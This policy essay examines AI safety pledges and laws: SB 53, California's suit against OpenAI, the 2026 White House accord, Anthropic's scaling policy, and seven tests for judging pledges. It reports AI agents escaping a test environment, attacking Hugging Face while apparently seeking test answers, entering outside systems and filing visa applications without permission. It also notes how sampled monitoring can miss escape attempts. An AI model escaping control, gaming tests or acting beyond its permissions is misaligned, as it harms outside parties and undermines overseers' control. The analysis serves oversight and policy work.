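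In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53. The group claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In 2024 an outside group could make a similar complaint about the White House commitments, but it could only embarrass the company, whereas under SB 53 it can ask the attorney general to seek a penalty.

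The law still depends heavily on such groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Singer, Bateman and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026), which describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. But officials are still working out which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort through incident reports.

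It is too early to judge several parts of these laws. California will publish its first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports in 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. New York's duties have not begun, and the European Commission has had the power to fine these companies for only four months. Repeating the White House scoring with 2026 documents would provide a useful comparison, because the 2024 scores predate all of these duties.

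### The Hugging Face attack and the OpenAI lawsuit

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over two and a half days. They seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has said that it learned from Hugging Face that the models had escaped.

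SB 53 did not cover the attack, an omission that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed. It may have learned from the attack or wanted a say in rules that now looked likely. Like StubHub, it may also have preferred a rule that binds its rivals too.

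California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped. It also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. Regulators have used the same principle against companies that broke their privacy policies.

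OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from instructions. He also promised to keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

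The investigation has already uncovered information that voluntary reporting had not. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta had subpoenaed the company on 30 September. The two totals may rest on different definitions of an incident, and OpenAI has not yet answered the complaint. Even so, they suggest that the company's public disclosures covered only about a third of the incidents.

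A subpoena does not guarantee full answers. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it has sued, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The two would owe $400,000 altogether if it counted 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted misleading assurances to a million customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is seeking a court order to change the company's practices as well, and that order could matter more than the money.

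The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating, and confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Neither company has been found to have broken the law.

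### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

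The accord set no dates, but the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
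| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for independent board members to meet and check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are much easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023. By January, anyone should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But a company could meet every deadline without making a model safer. It can keep the auditor promise by signing a contract, and it only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting. Each company will also choose and presumably pay its own auditor, which was a weakness of website privacy seals.

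Several legal threats came before the accord. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, had appeared in June, and on 23 July members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack made such bills more likely to pass, and California had announced its investigation of OpenAI. The accord therefore looks like pre-emptive self-regulation, although the timing does not prove that companies signed to avoid a law. They also faced bad publicity and had their own reasons to keep their agents from attacking other businesses.

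Federal legislation could also benefit the companies. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI development, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper concluded that this could override all three state laws on advanced AI (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A company might reasonably prefer one mild federal law to several state laws.

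The latest bills offer companies less. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place. All three would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the government could order emergency halts much sooner.

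The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing.

These bills may give the companies more reason to keep their promises. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January, as Hashim and colleagues note, so the second set of deadlines falls in the first month of a Congress that may be more willing to legislate. Open Magazine reports that the White House has also considered making the accord binding. Meeting the deadlines would fit the claim that the companies act mainly under legal pressure, but it would not show that the bills caused them to comply, because all six face the same bills.

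Microsoft and Amazon allow a partial comparison because both signed the 2023 commitments and develop advanced models, but neither signed the 2026 accord. If they hire safety auditors at about the same time as the six signatories, the bills or public opinion may matter more than the accord. If only the signatories hire them, the accord probably had some effect, although the companies that signed may have been more willing to hire auditors anyway.

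The harder test of the accord will come after the auditors start work. The companies have not set a date for the audits to end, and the auditors may still be working when Congress decides whether to pass a law.

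## How should an AI company's safety pledge be judged?

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. It may take years to learn whether the audits make AI models safer, but customers, investors and legislators have to decide now how far to rely on the promise. Platforms' past promises help with that decision, because the ones companies kept often differed from the ones they dropped in ways people could have noticed at the start.

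### Seven tests

A safety pledge deserves more trust if it passes these tests.

1. It names an observable act and a date. American phone carriers promised specific billing alerts by a set date, whereas chemical companies could keep their promise to reduce waste by using less office paper.
2. Keeping it costs the company something. A promise to describe what a model can do costs little, because customers want to know that anyway.
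3. An outsider with access checks it. The FTC's teenage testers could find out for themselves whether a shop sold violent games to children. TRUSTe, which websites paid for its privacy seal, allegedly skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it advertised.
4. Breaking it has a consequence. The nuclear industry's safety institute could report a bad plant to the regulator, while the chemical industry's programme had no real sanction.
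5. The company cannot quietly rewrite it. AI companies often left changes out of their accounts of revised safety frameworks, as Zhu found.
6. It binds rivals too. StubHub lost customers when it showed full prices and other ticket sites did not.
7. The legal threat behind it will last. The Network Advertising Initiative shrank to two members after the threat of a privacy law receded.

The tests can't simply be added up into a score. A vague promise fails most of them because nobody can check it or punish a breach. For a clear promise, outside checks and consequences probably matter most, because the voluntary schemes that failed usually had nobody willing to punish members that broke the rules. A legal threat matters less than supporters of regulation might expect, since some of the failed schemes began under one. This ranking rests on a handful of cases, so others could reasonably rank the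 tests differently.

A company will probably keep a safety pledge that requires little of it, but it might have behaved the same way without the pledge. A more demanding pledge could change much more, but the company also has more reason to abandon it.

Wang and colleagues, who scored the 2023 White House commitments, reached partly similar conclusions. They recommend precise commitments that fit each company's business and can be verified by the public. For example, companies could report after six months on what they had done to keep each promise. Such reports might show what the companies would have done without the commitments, which the scores could not show.

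The table applies the tests to the auditor promise and to the current safety framework of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

| Test | Auditor promise in the 2026 accord | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Observable act and date | Yes for hiring, no for finishing an audit | Yes for some goals |
| Cost | Low until an auditor finds a serious flaw | Lower than earlier versions seemed to imply |
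| Outside check with access | An outsider, but with no specified access | Reviewers see the company's risk reports |
| Consequence | No stated penalty | Some, through state law |
| No quiet rewriting | Yes | Mostly, since version 3.0 |
| Binds rivals | Six companies | No |
| Lasting legal threat | Uncertain | Some duties already in force |

### The auditor promise

Under the accord, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's safety controls are "operating as intended", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The White House later described a different job for the auditor, "to monitor model safety", as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Suppose a company's rule is to search the records of one test in a hundred for signs that a model tried to escape.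 If staff follow the rule, the control is operating as intended, even if models tried to escape in the other 99 tests.

The order of the deadlines adds to this problem. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have internal minimum standards for its controls, so some auditors may begin work before the company has decided what they should measure it against.

The accord also leaves open what the company must let an auditor see. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Website privacy seals had the same weakness. The accord has auditors report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. Customers and legislators might never hear of a bad report, though the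 directors may take it seriously.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one has announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that breaks its promise could still face a deception case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, as Stan reports, so he almost certainly knows what they promised. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

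The accord does better at preventing a company from changing its promise alone, because six executives and the president signed the same two pages in public. The six also share a deadline, so none gains an advantage by waiting for the others, but Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers have made no such promise.

The legal threat is harder to judge. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Legal pressure therefore comes mainly from the states and from the Congress that takes office in January, whose bills the president could veto.

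All six companies will probably name an auditor on time, because hiring one is cheap and people would notice if they didn't. Delaying a profitable model because of an auditor's findings would be much stronger evidence that a company takes its pledge seriously.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic itself pledges to do. The company's part includes a roadmap of safety goals and a series of reports on the risks of its models.

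Some of the goals name an act and a date, which makes them easy to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of improving its internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, so that by 1 January 2027 it would match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders the company rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. The page preserves the original wording and target date, so readers can see that Anthropic did not move the deadline. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and it had expressed only "moderate confidence" of reaching the goal.

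The framework now seems to promise less about whether Anthropic would stop if its models became too dangerous, which would be the most expensive promise to keep. Many people had understood earlier versions as a promise to pause even if rivals carried on. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and defends the change partly because other developers had not made similar commitments.

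Critics and supporters disagree about how much harm this did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It adds that the effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the new version and how other companies react.

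A company that admits it won't pause alone gives the public more accurate information than one that promises to pause and later doesn't. But someone who joined or supported Anthropic because of its old promise can't undo that decision, and has less reason to rely on its next promise. GovAI's argument suggests that a promise to pause would be more credible if it bound every leading developer.

The framework is more specific than the accord about outside checks. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said it would publish risk reports every three to six months and give outside reviewers "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" to them, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. This gives management less freedom to pick a lenient reviewer.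 But the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and reviewers who read a report see only what Anthropic included in it.

Anthropic may face consequences for breaking its framework, even though it calls the framework voluntary. California can seek a penalty under SB 53, but its power to enforce a particular promise may depend on whether that promise also appears in Anthropic's separate SB 53 compliance document. Anthropic also has a policy meant to prevent retaliation against staff who report breaches.

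Anthropic can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, and issued three new versions between late April and early July 2026. It published a marked-up copy with each one. That doesn't prevent Anthropic from weakening a promise, but it lets critics object immediately.

The accord covers several rivals and is hard for one company to alter, while Anthropic's framework is more detailed, gives outsiders more access and has some legal backing. Neither pledge clearly gives an outsider the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

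### Where AI may be worse than platforms

AI companies can harm people who have never bought anything from them. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had by September reported four other cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. eBay protects its buyers because unhappy buyers may leave, but people who aren't customers can't take their business elsewhere, so AI companies have less commercial reason to prevent harm to them.

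These victims had other ways of applying pressure. The visa applications prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force, which told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A government department can get a faster response than a shopper who has lost $50 to a scam, so the lack of pressure from customers is likely to matter most when victims are scattered and have little influence.

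The worst harms from AI would also be rare. Meta could count millions of scam complaints, but a company can't learn from complaints about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Liability also deters poorly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $500 million. Even a perfect court system would give it at most a tenth of the incentive it needs. This is the "judgment proof" problem in Hua and Spier's model of dishonest sellers, on a much larger scale.

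Rare catastrophes therefore strengthen the case for legal duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing and inspection. Their rarity also makes the platform evidence less informative. Researchers could measure whether scam advertisements fell after Taiwan changed its rules, but an AI company could keep every promise for ten years without anyone knowing whether doing so had prevented a disaster.

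Outsiders also see less of an AI company's work. Xiao could check loot boxes by playing the games, whereas most AI testing takes place on private computers. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, an advocacy group, complained to Transformer in 2024 that "we don't actually know the results" of the companies' attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from their own models. OpenAI later told California's investigators about far more losses of control than it had disclosed to the public, according to the state's complaint. The website privacy programmes may therefore be a better guide to AI pledges than loot boxes, because the important conduct of both websites and AI companies is hidden. The test of outside access deserves extra weight for the same reason.

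### Where AI may be better than platforms

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, which makes it easier for them to agree on a standard and for outsiders to notice who has not joined. Duball reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers were "moving together as one". The small number of companies is a reason to expect more of AI pledges than of Responsible Care. But a small group can just as easily agree on a weak standard, and in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, broad participation reduced demand for regulation more than any other factor tested.

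AI companies' employees have been unusually willing to criticise them in public. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI did not heed staff concerns about its security months before its models attacked Hugging Face. Staff can partly make up for outsiders' lack of access and understand the evidence better than most inspectors would. But the public heard of these warnings only after the attack. Platforms have had leaks too, including the documents on scam advertising at Meta, so the difference is one of degree. Outspoken staff make concealment riskier but don't ensure that managers listen.

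Many of the customers of AI companies are businesses, which can ask for evidence of safety before they sign a contract. A bank, unlike someone buying a phone charger on Amazon, has lawyers and engineers to examine an AI supplier. Investors may also ask questions. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Commercial pressure should therefore protect customers' data and make products more reliable, much as eBay's interests led it to offer a guarantee. It will do less for people outside the contract, because a bank has little reason to ask whether a model under development might attack somebody else's website.

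Some founders say they are worried about the dangers of what they are building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he has worked on AI risks since at least 2016 (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). On 30 November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Like Google's verification of advertisers and StubHub's display of full prices, the pause came without an obvious legal order, but it affects the company's main product.

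The pause is some evidence that concern can change what a company does, but it doesn't show what would happen without legal pressure, because the FTC had already subpoenaed Anthropic and several bills were before Congress. Amodei's essay also proposes principles for AI legislation. Like DuPont when it gave up its refrigerants, Anthropic may hope that acting first will help bring about a rule for everyone, which would stop rivals from profiting while it holds back. A few weeks is too short to tell whether the pause will be the costly, lasting voluntary protection that is missing from the platforms' record. It would be if Anthropic kept it up for a long time while competitors released similar models and no law was passed.

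### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

Voluntary pledges have advantages over laws, including speed. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the companies signed it, while Congress has not passed any of the proposed federal bills. Wang and colleagues add that companies can use pledges to try different methods, pursue aims other than avoiding legal risk and follow one approach across several countries.

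Pledges also show governments how a rule might work. Anthropic published the first AI safety framework in 2023, and according to GovAI, such frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Without them, legislators would have had to guess what a developer could reasonably document about dangerous capabilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomes the 2026 accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions about AI governance unanswered.

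A pledge also gives courts and regulators a public statement to compare with what the company did. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's assurances about its testing. Consumer law may be especially useful. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that it makes companies liable for what their autonomous AI agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not cover as much.

A pledge risks replacing the law it was supposed to prepare for. Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that the White House commitments could become either a "building block for or a blocker to" regulation. Wang and colleagues note that the signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law, and Duball describes the new accord as a stopgap.

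A company's voluntary promises can reduce the pressure for binding rules. The FCC shelved its rule on phone bills after the carriers promised alerts, and Meta planned to offer voluntary measures a year before it expected a rule on verifying advertisers. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a modest voluntary programme can weaken demand for a law. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar effect in AI, where a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

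It is much harder to show that pledges have delayed AI law. Congress was divided and Trump opposed legislation for his own reasons, so a federal law might have failed even without the companies' pledges. California, New York and the European Union passed laws despite those pledges, and borrowed from them. The states' experience supports the hopeful view that pledges can help bring about regulation, while the federal record is consistent with both that view and the view that they delay it. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His claim goes further than the evidence, since a pledge can lay the ground for the regulation he wants.

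Legislators could reduce the risk of delay by treating a pledge as a trial with an end date. They would need to decide in advance what counts as failure, which the British government did not do for the loot box principles. For instance, Congress could announce that it will make audits compulsory if, by mid-2027, any of the six companies has not let its auditor examine its records of testing incidents.
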